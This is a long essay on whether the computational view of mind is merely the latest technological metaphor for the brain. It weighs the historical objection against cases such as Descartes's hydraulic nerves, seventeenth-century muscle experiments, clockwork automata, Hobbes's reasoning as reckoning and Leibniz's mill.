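# Is the computational view of mind just another technological metaphor?

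## The objection and how to test it

The computational view of mind is the claim that thinking is computation carried out by the brain. Thinking here includes recognising a face, remembering a name and choosing a move in chess. Mathematicians, engineers and psychologists developed the view in the 1940s and 1950s, when the first electronic computers appeared, and most cognitive scientists now assume it in their work. The claim that consciousness is also computation is stronger, and a person can reject it while accepting that thinking is computation.

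People compared the brain to machines long before they had computers. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes likened the working of the nerves to the hydraulics of moving statues. Others preferred clockwork, nineteenth-century physiologists wrote of telegraph wires, and around 1900 the telephone exchange became a popular comparison. These comparisons now seem quaint, and many critics infer that the computer comparison eventually will too, because the computer is just the machine that impresses people at present. This historical objection may be correct, though it is probably popular partly because it requires no knowledge of neuroscience or computer science.

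### Who makes it

John Searle, the philosopher who wrote *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, gave the version of the objection that most later ones resemble. Searle wrote that because people understand the brain poorly, they are always tempted to use the latest technology as a model for it. The model was the telephone switchboard in Searle's childhood and is now the digital computer. Earlier, the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington had compared the brain to a telegraph system, Sigmund Freud to hydraulic and electromagnetic systems, Leibniz to a mill, and some ancient Greeks, Searle had heard, to a catapult. A reviewer in The Spectator (1984) repeats most of the list, so it was circulating by then.

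The psychologist Robert Epstein argues in *The empty brain* (2016) that the computer metaphor "will certainly be cast aside at some point", replaced either by another metaphor or by actual knowledge. Epstein draws on six metaphors for the mind from George Zarkadakis's book *In Our Own Image* (2015): clay that a god infused with spirit, flowing fluids, machines of springs and gears, electricity and chemistry, the telegraph, and the computer. Epstein also reports asking researchers at a leading institute to explain intelligent behaviour without the vocabulary of computing. They could not, even months later, and Epstein concludes that the metaphor is hard to give up. A defender of the computational view would say that the vocabulary is hard to give up because it helps explain intelligent behaviour.

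The biologist Matthew Cobb tells this history at book length in *The Idea of the Brain* (2020). *Peak Brain* (Cowles, 2020), a review of the book, describes how technologies anchor the metaphors, which in turn anchor how people think about the brain. Cobb is milder than Epstein. According to Science News' *‘The Idea of the Brain’ explores the evolution of neuroscience*, he takes the mere existence of objections to the computer metaphor as one sign that it is ending, but does not think the comparison was a waste. In *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (2021), Cobb writes that the next metaphor is hard to predict because it will probably come from a technology that nobody yet knows. The neuroscientist David Eagleman, in a podcast with Cobb as guest, extends the list of technologies to large language models.

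Even defenders of the computational view concede that science has a poor record of comparing the brain to technology. The psychologist Gary Marcus admits this at the start of *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (2015), and adds the hologram to the list of failed comparisons.

### The argument in steps

Put as an induction, the objection runs as follows.

1. In each period, people have explained the brain by comparing it to the most advanced technology they had.
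2. They later gave up every one of the earlier comparisons, because the brain turned out to work differently.
3. The comparison with the computer is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and nothing relevant sets it apart.
4. Therefore people will probably give up the comparison with the computer too, and for the same reason.

Without its last clause, the conclusion would be only a prediction that the computational view will go out of fashion, which can happen to a true theory. The argument resembles the "pessimistic induction" in philosophy of science, which starts from the many theories that scientists once accepted and now reject, and concludes that present theories are probably false as well.

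If one grants the premises, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the induction's strength. Assuming complete ignorance of the failure rate at the start, the chance that the next case fails after *n* failures in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For Epstein's five earlier metaphors, that is 6/7, or about 86 percent, which is high but short of "certainly". If only three of the five are real cases, the figure drops to 4/5. More important, using the rule means treating the new case as another member of the same group, which is exactly what premise 3 asserts. Specific evidence about brains and computation, for or against, would soon outweigh this estimate.

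### Checking the lists

Premise 1 rests on the lists, and several of their entries do not hold up. Searle names no Greek who compared the brain to a catapult and offers the story only with the words "I am told", so it cannot count as a case until someone finds the text. Leibniz did write about a mill, but he used it to argue that machinery could never explain perception. Epstein derives the theory of the humours from the hydraulic engineering of the third century BCE, but the theory is at least a century older. The Hippocratic treatise *On the Nature of Man*, which historians usually date to around 400 BCE, already explains health and disease by blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. The entry about God breathing into clay does not involve an advanced technology.

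The lists also contradict each other. Epstein associates Descartes with springs and gears, whereas Marcus and Cobb associate him with hydraulics. Searle says Freud compared the brain to a hydraulic or electromagnetic system, while Marcus says he compared it to a steam engine. Epstein says the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph, but in the 1863 passage that Cobb quotes, Helmholtz compares the nerves to telegraph wires, a much narrower claim.

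The claim that people compared the brain to "the most advanced technology they had" is also too strong. A reader of a blog post on the subject pointed out that nobody said the brain was an aeroplane when the aeroplane was the newest and most exciting technology. People chose machines that carry signals or govern movement, which suggests that something about the brain guided the choice.

A weaker version of premise 1 still holds. The people who compared the mind to hydraulics (as Descartes did), clockwork, the telegraph and the telephone exchange did borrow from the machines around them. But these four cases don't amount to an unbroken tradition since antiquity, and they aren't quite independent, because the telegraph and the telephone exchange are closely related.

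### Why tools turn into theories

A pattern is better evidence when someone can explain what causes it. In *Mind as Computer* (1996), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein offer an explanation they call the tools-to-theories heuristic. Scientists who use a new tool every day come to draw new concepts for their theories from it, and colleagues who also use the tool then accept the resulting theories more readily.

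Their first example is statistics. Before psychologists learned inferential statistics, almost no theories treated perception or judgement as statistical inference. Such theories won general acceptance only after the methods had become standard in psychology, around 1955. The second example is the computer. In a later chapter, *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount how Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954 and began later that summer to think of humans and computers alike as systems that manipulate symbols. Most psychologists were slower to accept the idea. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which ought to have been sympathetic, the computer ran for an average of 83 hours a week in 1965–66, 56 of them taken up by debugging and maintenance. As late as 1969 the Center had run no simulations of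 thinking. Acceptance came with personal computers in the late 1970s. The timing fits only loosely, since Simon estimated that the number of researchers in the new psychology at Carnegie Mellon had doubled or tripled over a period starting around 1973, and the first Apple went on sale in 1976.

The most damaging detail comes from Simon, who wrote that because computers of the time did one thing after another, it was "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He carried a limitation of the computer directly into a theory of the mind. Gigerenzer and Thomas Sturm describe the wider danger that psychologists who test theories with a tool may favour the theories that match it, which would make the test partly circular.

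For the historical objection, this means that the popularity of the computational view is weak evidence for its truth, because psychologists might have embraced it once they had computers whether or not it was true. It does not follow that the view is false, since there can later be good reasons to believe a theory that was proposed for a bad one. The mechanism also fits the older cases poorly. Descartes did no research with garden statues, and a physiologist could compare nerves to telegraph wires without ever operating a telegraph.

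Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe some history that counts against premise 3. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables like factory work. A few mathematicians devised the formulae, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers did nothing but add and subtract. Charles Babbage then set out to replace the workers with machinery. So engineers modelled the computer, unlike the fountain or the telegraph, on people doing clerical work, before Simon used it as a model of people.

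In *Brains as Computers* (2022), the neuroscientist Romain Brette uses the same fact to argue against the computational view. Words such as "memory" and "calculation" described people before they described machines, so it is neither surprising nor a discovery that they fit people when neuroscientists apply them to people again. Brette grants that a person who multiplies by the school method is following instructions as a computer does. The open question is whether all the rest of mental life, including seeing, deciding and moving, consists of following instructions unconsciously.

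### One truth behind all the comparisons?

In *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, a blog post published by February 2026, Steven Byrnes accepts the history but disputes premise 2. He argues that people never really gave up the earlier comparisons as false. Clockwork, hydraulics, telephone exchanges and silicon chips can all run algorithms, and writers in every period who sensed that the brain does too compared it to whichever of these machines they knew. On this view, the successive comparisons are improving illustrations of one idea. Byrnes avoids saying "the brain is a computer" because it leads people to ask which part is the hardware and which the software. A mechanical adding machine runs an algorithm without any such division.

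Byrnes offers a thought experiment to show that the claim has content. About 0.2 percent of the neurons in the human central nervous system, mostly cells of the retina, deal directly with physical input and output. Suppose surgeons removed the other 99.8 percent and linked what was left by radio to a fast enough computer with the right program. Byrnes holds that the person would function as well as before. A computer could not replace a spleen or a lung in this way, because it cannot, for example, carry oxygen to the blood.

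The thought experiment involves a definite claim about brains, though nobody has performed it. It does not support the claim about history. A telegraph wire delivers its message unchanged, so comparing a nerve to one describes transmission, not algorithms. Descartes's statues moved because water pushed them. Descartes and Helmholtz may have had an inkling of what Byrnes means, but only their own texts can show it, and Byrnes does not examine them. Byrnes is also hard on Cobb, whose lesson he sums up as neuroscientists "grasping at straws". Cobb credits several of the metaphors with real insight, and finds no sign that the "wiring diagram", a descendant of the telegraph and the exchange, is going out of fashion. That last observation helps Byrnes, since it shows that people have kept one of these comparisons.

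### What the words mean

Much of the disagreement over premise 3 is about whether the computational view is a metaphor at all. A metaphor borrows words from one field for another, as when a neuroscientist writes that the brain "stores" a face without explaining the comparison further. An analogy states which features match, for example that a neuron corresponds to a relay and its firing to the relay's closing. A theory makes claims that evidence can refute. The same idea can start as a metaphor, become an analogy, and later become a theory.

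When Gigerenzer and Goldstein sent Simon their manuscript, he objected to the word "metaphor" in the title, insisting that programs that simulate human thought were psychological theories with the same standing as the equations of physics. He had a point even about seriality, the feature he took from the computer, because it led him to build a model of memory in which the amount a person learns is roughly proportional to the time spent, which experimenters can test. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, allows that there is a case for calling "the brain runs algorithms" a theory, but denies that being abstract keeps a term from being metaphorical. To "cast light" on an issue is still a metaphor, though it refers to no particular lamp.

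An algorithm is a procedure of definite steps that turns inputs into outputs, such as adding two numbers column by column and carrying where necessary. Brette stresses how much this definition excludes. The planets obey laws, and an astronomer can compute their positions with an algorithm, but the planets do not orbit the sun by performing a sequence of elementary operations. Similarly, a neuron can obey exact equations without running an algorithm, so a defender of the computational view needs to explain what the steps are.

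The word "computer" causes the most trouble. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, to whom Brette was partly replying, argued in 2022 that the dispute comes from using the word in two senses. Computer scientists use it for "physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function", that is, any function whose values some algorithm can find. The machinery need not be made of silicon. They hold that a brain qualifies because a person with pencil, paper and unlimited time could work through any program, whereas a thrown ball does not because it can only follow the paths that balls take. In common use, a computer is a programmable device that people build, typically one that takes its instructions in sequence and keeps its data in a separate memory. Richards and Lillicrap conclude that the brain is literally a computer in the first sense and plainly not one in the second, and that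 people should stop arguing about it.

The critics are mostly thinking of everyday computers. Marcus observes that they tend to target serial, stored-program machines, and Epstein argues at length from bytes, registers and exact copies. *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer* (2016), a blog reply to Epstein, makes fun of this with an invented Victorian who hears of a flying machine, asks what kind of feathers it has, and declares that it cannot fly when told it has none.

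Still, the distinction proves less than Richards and Lillicrap suppose. If the brain is a computer in the computer scientist's sense, then calling it one does not compare it to a gadget, and premise 3 fails for that sentence. But the computational view of mind also claims that people do things like recognise faces by carrying out algorithms, and a person's ability to carry out any algorithm on paper does not show this. Brette also rejects the definition, arguing that a computer must be programmable and a brain is not. And computer scientists use the word less uniformly than the argument requires. A reader told Byrnes that in their jargon any machine that runs an algorithm is a computer, which would include the adding machine that Richards and Lillicrap's definition excludes.

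### Five questions

The premises make no distinction among the comparisons, but a fountain, a telegraph wire and a universal computing machine may differ in the respects that matter. Five questions bring out these differences.

1. What did people match with what?
2. Did they mean it literally?
3. What did it let them predict or measure?
4. What result told against it?
5. What survived?

The answer to the first question often narrows the claim, as with Helmholtz, who was describing nerves, not brains. The second and third questions bear on premise 3 because they separate figures of speech from theories. If the old comparisons were only figures of speech and the computational view makes correct predictions, the old failures are weak evidence against it. If the old comparisons also made correct predictions and still failed, the objection is stronger than its proponents have shown. The last two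 questions test premise 2, since an idea drawn from a comparison with a machine can be correct even after people abandon the comparison.

In 1969 Karl Pribram seriously proposed that memory is stored like a hologram. Gomez-Marin's 2022 commentary on *Metaphors We Live By* explains that each part of the record could contain the whole, so a memory would have no single location. Cobb cites the hologram as a comparison with a new technology that brought little insight and was not widely adopted. It therefore counts as a failed comparison, but in the sense that it never caught on. That gives little reason to expect the same of the computational view, which thousands of researchers have used for seventy years.

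## Descartes's hydraulic nerves

The hydraulic comparison comes closest of any on the critics' lists to supporting the historical objection, because it was a detailed theory of how nerves work and experiments showed it to be wrong. Descartes set it out in the early 1630s in *Treatise on the Human Being* (also translated as *Treatise of Man*), but held the book back after the Catholic Church condemned Galileo. It came out in Latin in 1662 and in French in 1664, more than ten years after he died.

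### Pipes, water and a keeper

Descartes asks the reader to suppose a "statue or machine made of earth" that God makes as similar to a human body as possible, and explains how it would move. The heart warms the blood and sends the liveliest parts of it to the brain. There the finest particles pass through holes too narrow for the coarser ones and become animal spirits, which he describes as a very subtle wind or a very pure flame. The spirits fill the brain's cavities, leave through pores in their walls and run down the hollow nerves into the muscles.

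Descartes compares the body part by part to the fountains in the royal gardens, where running water moved statues and even made them play instruments or speak words.

| In the garden | In the body |
|---|---|
| Water | Animal spirits |
| The source of the water | The heart |
| The control pit, where all the pipes meet | The cavities of the brain |
| Pipes | Nerves |
| Engines and springs that move the statues | Muscles and tendons |
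| Visitors who step on a flagstone | Objects that act on the senses |
| The keeper of the fountains | The rational soul |

Visitors unknowingly set off the moving figures by stepping on flagstones. Anyone who walked towards a bathing Diana made her hide in the reeds, and anyone who followed her brought out Neptune with his trident. The keeper didn't have to do anything for this to happen. He went to the control pit only to start, stop or change the movements, and Descartes gives the soul the same job. Descartes kept the soul in his theory because he believed that no machine could reason generally.

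Descartes's best-known example is a foot near a fire. The fast-moving particles of the fire push against the skin, and this pulls a thin thread that runs inside the nerve to the brain. The thread opens a pore in the wall of a cavity there, just as pulling one end of a cord rings a bell at the other end. Spirits then flow out through the pore and down the nerves, which serve as pipes as well as casings for the threads. The spirits flow to the muscles that pull the foot back, to those that turn the eyes and head towards the fire, and to those that bring the hands forward and bend the body to protect it.

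Descartes also explained what the spirits do when they reach the muscles, in a passage quoted in *Bringing Muscles into Focus; the First Two Millennia*, a chapter of Dorothy Needham's *Machina Carnis*. In his account, muscles work in opposed pairs, one to bend a joint and one to straighten it, and both always contain some spirits. When the brain sends slightly more to one muscle, small openings let the spirits in its partner rush across. The first muscle swells and shortens while the second goes limp and lengthens. The brain needs to supply very little, and the pair as a whole hardly swells.

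### What was old and what was new

Descartes's nerve fluid came from an older medical tradition, not from the gardens. Needham traces it to the physicians of Alexandria in the third century BCE. One of them, Erasistratus, held that the brain sends a spirit through hollow nerves and that a muscle filled with it grows broader and shorter. (*A century of exercise physiology* credits his older contemporary Herophilus with this theory of contraction.) Galen, the most influential physician of the Roman Empire, kept the spirits in the nerves, and European doctors followed him for some 1,300 years. The ideas of the fluid, the hollow nerves and the swelling muscles were therefore about nineteen centuries old when Descartes wrote.

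The statues gave Descartes a way to explain most movements without the soul. A single stream of water could produce very different movements depending only on how the pipes ran, and a visitor's foot was enough to set one off. Descartes makes a similar point with a church organ, whose harmony depends on the air, the pipes and how the air is distributed among them, not on how the organ looks from outside. Aristotle had already compared animals to automatic puppets that a tiny movement sets going, and this Greek comparison is much better documented than the catapult comparison that Searle mentions.

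The comparison with waterworks also made the old doctrine easier to test. For Galen's followers, the spirits were so mysterious that it was hard to say what evidence would count against them. Descartes treated them as an ordinary fluid that takes up space and needs an open channel, so experimenters could look for it.

### Does a contracting muscle swell?

A biceps bulges when it contracts, which could mean that fluid has filled it or only that it grows thicker as it shortens. Measuring the muscle's total volume can settle the question, because the volume must rise if fluid comes in from outside. Descartes's theory also implies that a muscle disconnected from the brain should not contract, a cut nerve should leak, and a tied nerve should swell above the knot.

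Jan Swammerdam, a young Dutch anatomist, first tested whether muscles need a connection to the brain to contract. In Paris in December 1664 he cut the heart out of a living frog, and the frog kept swimming. When he then removed its brain, it stopped. This agreed with Descartes. But when Swammerdam stroked the cut ends of the nerves with a scalpel, the muscles contracted, though no spirits could have reached them from the brain. He then removed a thigh muscle together with its nerve, and the muscle shortened whenever he irritated the nerve.

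By about 1667 Swammerdam had also measured the muscle's volume. He put a frog's thigh muscle in an airtight glass tube with a narrow end, led the nerve out through a small hole in the side, and placed a drop of water in the narrow part. If the muscle swelled, it would push air up the tube and the drop would rise. When he irritated the nerve, the drop sank so slightly that he could hardly see it. With a frog's heart in place of the thigh muscle, the drop sank clearly at every beat, so neither muscle had swelled. Swammerdam trusted the heart result because the effect was larger, and made excuses for the thigh muscle. But the thigh muscle had given the correct result, that volume stays practically the same, while the beating heart had probably squeezed air trapped inside it. He showed his experiments to visitors, but the full account appeared only in the 1730s, in *The Book of Nature*, more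 than fifty years after his death.

In a book of 1677, the English physician Francis Glisson described a test in which a muscular man put his bare arm into a large glass tube, with bandages sealing the opening around his upper arm. Water was added until it rose into a small funnel at the side of the tube. The water sank when the man tensed his muscles and rose when he relaxed them. Glisson concluded that muscle fibres shorten by a power of their own and do not need spirits to inflate them.

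Glisson may not have been the first to do this experiment. The Royal Society's *Experiment involving animal muscles* is a drawing of a metal case for the arm with a thin glass pipe cemented to it. According to its catalogue entry, members heard Jonathan Goddard's account of such an experiment on 16 December 1669, and he had already performed it for them. The order is uncertain because Glisson had written most of his book by 1662, but he says the experiment had silenced supporters of the inflation theory "for some time past".

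The arm is weaker evidence against Descartes than the frog. It contains both muscles of each pair, so spirits moving between them would not change the water level. Tense muscles also press blood out of the arm, which would explain why the water fell. Swammerdam's frog muscle had no opposing muscle and no blood supply. A defender of Descartes could still say that the stump of nerve held enough spirits for a few contractions, but then the muscle should have swollen a little. *Observations on Muscular Contraction* describes a later test by the physician Gilbert Blane, who put the back half of an eel in a flask of water and narrowed the neck to the width of a thermometer tube. When he pricked the tail with a wire, the eel contracted violently, but the water level did not change.

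Anatomists also found no such fluid when they cut nerves, as Cobb notes in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, although a believer could reply that the spirits were too fine to see. It was harder to explain away the fact that a nerve did not swell when tied, since even an invisible fluid should build up behind a knot. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* (Parker, 2018) lists this among the seventeenth-century findings against animal spirits.

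### Why the spirits survived

These results should have ended the theory, but it lasted until the end of the eighteenth century. Parker argues that physiologists dismissed the findings or explained them away because they had nothing to replace the spirits with. Swammerdam could only suggest that a nerve carries something like the vibration that runs along a board when someone taps one end. Giovanni Borelli, an Italian mathematician, agreed that a shock travels down the nerve, but still believed the nerve contained a juice. He thought the shock squeezed a few drops into the muscle, where something like fermentation then inflated it.

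The Swiss physiologist Albrecht von Haller went further in the mid-eighteenth century. He knew the argument from the tied nerve and rejected it. He ruled out air, ether and electricity as the nervous fluid and decided that it must be "an element of its own kind", too subtle for the senses and known only by its effects. No experiment with a tube of water could count against such a fluid, so Haller had undone the improvement that Descartes made.

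Luigi Galvani's experiments on frogs, published in 1791, finally offered an alternative explanation, that nerves and muscles work by electricity. Most physiologists accepted it over the next few decades. They gave up the spirits because of evidence about nerves, not because fountains had become less popular. For the fluid, at least, this supports the second premise of the historical objection, that people drop these comparisons because the brain turns out to work differently.

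### Steno's advice

The Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno criticised Descartes without rejecting machines as a guide. He lectured on the brain in Paris in 1665 and published the lecture in 1669. Koehler (2019) quotes the opening, in which Steno says he will not promise to satisfy his audience's curiosity about the brain, because he knows nothing about it. According to Kermit's summary in *New insights into brain research*, the rest covers the usual errors, the need for new techniques and a plan for future work. Steno also warns that dissection changes the thing being studied.

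Descartes needed the pineal gland, a small body deep in the brain, to lean easily in any direction so that it could aim the spirits at different pores. Steno replied that its attachments hold it in place. He was more lenient about the treatise as a whole, because he thought Descartes had only meant to describe a machine that could do what people do. He blamed the followers who took it for real anatomy. The philosopher Georges Canguilhem later used Steno's lecture to stress how much Descartes's man differs from the anatomist's. Andrault (2016) finds Steno's judgement more ambiguous than Canguilhem's reading suggests.

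Steno recommended treating the brain as a machine, taking it apart and finding out what the pieces do. In an essay for the testing company TÜV SÜD, Cobb writes that researchers have followed this advice for over 350 years, while the meaning of "machine" has changed several times. The advice does not require the brain to resemble any particular machine, so it could outlast the comparison with fountains. Cobb also says that the brain is not a computer but is more like a computer than like a clock. If so, some comparisons are better than others, and the failure of one is weaker evidence against the next.

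### Freud's blocked streams

Hydraulic language returned two centuries later with Sigmund Freud, who had trained as a neurologist. In 1895 he drafted a *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, in which a quantity of excitation flows through neurons, fills them and presses for discharge. He knew that nerve signals are electrical, but words for electricity such as "current" and "flow" come from water, as Cobb points out in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*. That may be why Searle described Freud's model as both hydraulic and electromagnetic. In 1905 Freud compared libido, his term for sexual energy, to a stream that fills side channels when its main bed is blocked.

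Freud never gave a unit for this quantity or a way to measure it, so he had no test like Swammerdam's drop of water. Because a blocked stream can come out anywhere, almost any symptom fits the picture. The picture did encourage one testable idea, that venting anger reduces it, though more among Freud's popularisers than in his own later work. When the psychologist Brad Bushman tested this in 2002, students who hit a punching bag while thinking about someone who had criticised their work ended up angrier than students who sat quietly.

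### The five questions

Descartes compared the nerves, muscles and brain cavities to parts of a garden's waterworks, and the thinking part to the keeper, a person rather than a machine. His theory therefore covered movement and the bodily side of sensation and memory but not reasoning, so it never competed with the claim that thinking is computation. The garden was an illustration, and he presented the whole body as a supposition, but he meant the fluid and tubes literally, and later physiologists took them that way. Unlike Freud's version, his let experimenters predict that a contracting muscle would change in volume and test this with a tube of water. They found that muscles did not swell, and that they contracted even without the brain.

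Most of what failed in Descartes's theory was inherited from Alexandria, and what he took from the statues held up better. Physiologists still explain a reflex as a signal that travels in and out along nerves and moves the body without a decision, although the signal is electrical and uses different fibres in each direction. Descartes's theory is thus one real case that supports the historical objection, since it was a serious theory that borrowed from a machine and turned out to be false. But its false claim was about what flows through the nerves, and the computational view includes no such claim. Engineers have even built computing devices that run on water.

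## Clockwork and the thinking machine

Descartes left reasoning to the soul, and clockwork led later writers to ask whether a machine could also reason. Once someone has wound a clock, it runs without a keeper, and the shapes of its wheels determine everything it does. Descartes compared the body to a clock as well as to the fountains, which is why the critics' lists disagree about him. He ends his treatise on the human body by saying that the body's functions follow from the arrangement of its organs, as a clock's movements follow from its weights and wheels.

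Comparing the mind to clockwork can support two claims. One is that the brain obeys mechanical law, meaning that everything it does follows from its parts and ordinary physical causes, without a soul intervening. The other is that it works by gears and springs. The first claim doesn't require the second, and most people who wrote about clockwork minds seem to have accepted only the first.

### Vaucanson's musicians

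In 1738 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a life-size mechanical flute player in Paris. The figure actually played its flute, using bellows for breath and moving its lips, tongue and fingers to shape the notes of a dozen tunes. Vaucanson soon added a mechanical pipe player and a duck. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Jacques de Vaucanson*, a drum hidden in the pedestal drove the duck, which flapped its wings, drank, ate grain and later dropped a pellet. The digestion was faked, since the grain went no further than the neck and the droppings were loaded beforehand.

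The pipe player was more instructive. A pipe has only a few holes, so most of its notes depend on how hard the player blows. Because he had to build a machine that could do this, Vaucanson learned that the pressure a note needs depends on the note before it, and that human pipers adjusted for this without knowing it.

The automata showed that skilled performance does not require a soul. But they played the same notes whether or not anyone was in the room. In this respect clockwork was a poorer model of an animal than the garden statues, which responded to a visitor's footsteps.

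### La Mettrie's watch

In *Man a Machine*, the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie extended the clockwork comparison to the soul. According to Ann Thomson's edition, *Machine Man*, the book came out anonymously in Leiden towards the end of 1747, with 1748 on the title page. La Mettrie calls the human body a large watch that uses food to wind its own springs. He calls the soul the mainspring, by which he means a material part of the brain. In his view, people have more wheels and springs than apes, just as a clock that shows the movements of the planets has more than an ordinary watch.

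His evidence is mostly medical. Fever, opium, coffee and a heavy meal all change how people think. He also describes body parts that move on their own. A frog's heart beats for an hour or more outside the frog. A cockerel beheaded by a drunken soldier ran into a wall, turned round and kept running. Pieces of a polyp, a small freshwater animal, each grow into a whole polyp within about a week.

The medical cases show that thinking depends on the body, but a follower of Descartes could answer that a soul works badly through a damaged body. The severed parts are stronger evidence for mechanical law, since it is hard to say where the cockerel's soul was. They also count against taking the comparison with a watch literally, because a wheel stops when someone takes it out of a watch, and no fragment of a watch grows into a new one.

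La Mettrie did not mean the gears literally. Elsewhere in the book he compares the brain's fibres to harpsichord strings that sound back the words that reach them, and part of the brain to the screen of a magic lantern, an early slide projector. He also still describes animal spirits running through the nerves. An article from EBSCO suggests that "mechanism" would convey his meaning better than "machine". In 1745 he had objected to Descartes's calling animals machines, because that denied them thought and feeling. In *Man a Machine* he still held that animals think and feel, but he now called both animals and people machines. He did not claim to know how these machines feel. He classed thought, like electricity, as a property of matter, and admitted that he could not see what linked it to matter's other properties.

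Mechanical law survived, though in a broader form than eighteenth-century writers had in mind. For many of them, a mechanical cause was one body pushing another, and physiologists later had to add electricity and chemistry. Pushing and pulling explain some of how the body works. Borelli treated bones as levers and calculated the forces on them, as researchers still do. But *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* finds that there was never any evidence for the mechanical ideas about the brain. The word "impression" comes from one of these ideas, the belief that things press their shape into the brain.

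### Reasoning as reckoning

La Mettrie compares the body to a watch, but he explains reasoning as the use of signs. In his example, a child who labels one stick 1 and another 2 can count them, and can go on to learn all of arithmetic. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had made a similar division a century earlier in *Leviathan* (1651). He described the body as clockwork, with the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels, but he compared reasoning to bookkeeping.

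In Part I of the book, Hobbes says that reasoning is adding parcels into a total or subtracting one sum from another. When people reason in words, the parcels are names. Two names make a statement, two statements make a syllogism (all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal), and many syllogisms make a demonstration. Lawyers add laws to facts to find out who is in the right. Hobbes calls reason in this sense "nothing but Reckoning" and says it applies only where things can be added or subtracted.

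Hobbes's account comes much closer to the computational view of mind than the watch does. It treats thinking as a set of operations on symbols and leaves open what carries them out. Its weakness is that Hobbes never says how to add a law to a fact. A clerk can add numbers by following a rule, but "adding" laws is a metaphor. Mathematicians began to fill this gap only in the nineteenth century, when George Boole published an algebra for part of logic.

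Machines that could do arithmetic already existed. Blaise Pascal began work on one in 1642, as a teenager, to help his father with tax accounts. Each digit has a wheel with ten positions, and the user adds a number by turning the wheels. When a wheel passes from 9 to 0, it releases a weighted lever that pushes the next wheel forward by one. The machine carries out the usual algorithm for addition. Pascal later wrote that its effects come closer to thought than anything animals do, but that, unlike animals, it does nothing to suggest it has a will.

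At twenty, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz endorsed Hobbes's view that everything the mind does is computation. In 1673 he showed the Royal Society an unfinished calculating machine that multiplied by repeated addition. He did not tie calculation to gears, and in 1679 he described a machine that would do binary arithmetic with balls that dropped through holes into channels.

Pascal and Leibniz used clockmakers' parts, but neither Hobbes's idea nor the arithmetic depends on clocks. Hobbes took his model from people keeping accounts, much as Babbage later took his from people adding and subtracting in de Prony's workshop.

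### Descartes's universal instrument

La Mettrie thought that after Vaucanson a mechanical talking man was no longer impossible. Descartes had already argued that this kind of skill would not be enough to make a machine pass for a human. In part five of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), he says that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and appearance of an ape from a real ape, but that we could still tell a machine in human form from a real person.

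The machine might utter words, even suitable ones. If someone touched it in one place, it could ask what they wanted, and if they touched it in another, it could cry out that it was hurt. But it could not arrange words in new ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. It would also do some things better than people, as a clock keeps better time, but its failures at other things would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

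Descartes bases both predictions on the same argument. Reason is a universal instrument that people can use on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He considers it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough arrangements for all the occasions of life, which in his day meant too unlikely to take seriously, not self-contradictory.

Descartes's argument concerns what machines can do, not whether they feel. His example of a machine that cries out suggests that he would not have taken a complaint of pain as proof of pain. He predicts that machines will fail at something, so a machine that succeeds at it can refute his argument.

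Vaucanson's flute player fits the premise well, since Vaucanson had to build each of its dozen tunes into the mechanism. Pascal's adding machine, built within a few years of the *Discourse*, does not fit it, because a single arrangement of six wheels handles about 500 billion different sums, every pair of numbers with a total below a million. It could only add and subtract, however, and Descartes might have replied that each kind of task still needs its own machine. Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a machine made of gears, would have removed that limit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that one machine can carry out any algorithm. Language models now give relevant answers on almost any subject, which Descartes said no machine would do. His other test, acting sensibly in every situation, is harder to apply because people do not always pass it.

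La Mettrie challenged the argument differently, by proposing to teach language to a young ape with the methods that the physician Johann Conrad Amman had used with deaf pupils. If it worked, a creature that Descartes considered a mere machine would talk. Descartes had already argued that animals must lack more than the organs of speech, since parrots can pronounce words but can't converse, while deaf people who cannot speak invent signs. Although Descartes was wrong about machines, he was closer to the truth about apes than La Mettrie was. When psychologists taught apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s, the apes learned many signs but little or no grammar.

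He looked at the automata of his time and concluded that no machine could ever reason. The technology of the day misled him as a sceptic, much as, according to the historical objection, it misleads people who compare the brain to machines.

### Inside Leibniz's mill

The mill on Searle's list matters only because it is large enough for a person to enter. In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, Leibniz asks the reader to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as if into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception must belong to a simple substance, meaning one without parts, and not to a machine.

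Unlike Descartes, Leibniz sets no limit here on what a machine can do, since he begins by supposing that it thinks. He did not need such a limit, because he believed that God had set up body and soul to stay coordinated without affecting each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that, on this view, a person's foot moves because the motion was in the body's programme from the start. The same must be true of the mouth when a person speaks, so a talking machine would not have refuted him.

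By "perception" Leibniz means any state in which one thing represents many, and he criticises Descartes's followers for ignoring perceptions that nobody is aware of. His argument is therefore not directly about conscious feeling either. He denies that the parts of a machine can explain perception, but scholars disagree about how he reaches this conclusion. Duncan, in *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, says that it is not clear how the argument works, and *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three earlier readings, partly defends one and adds a fourth.

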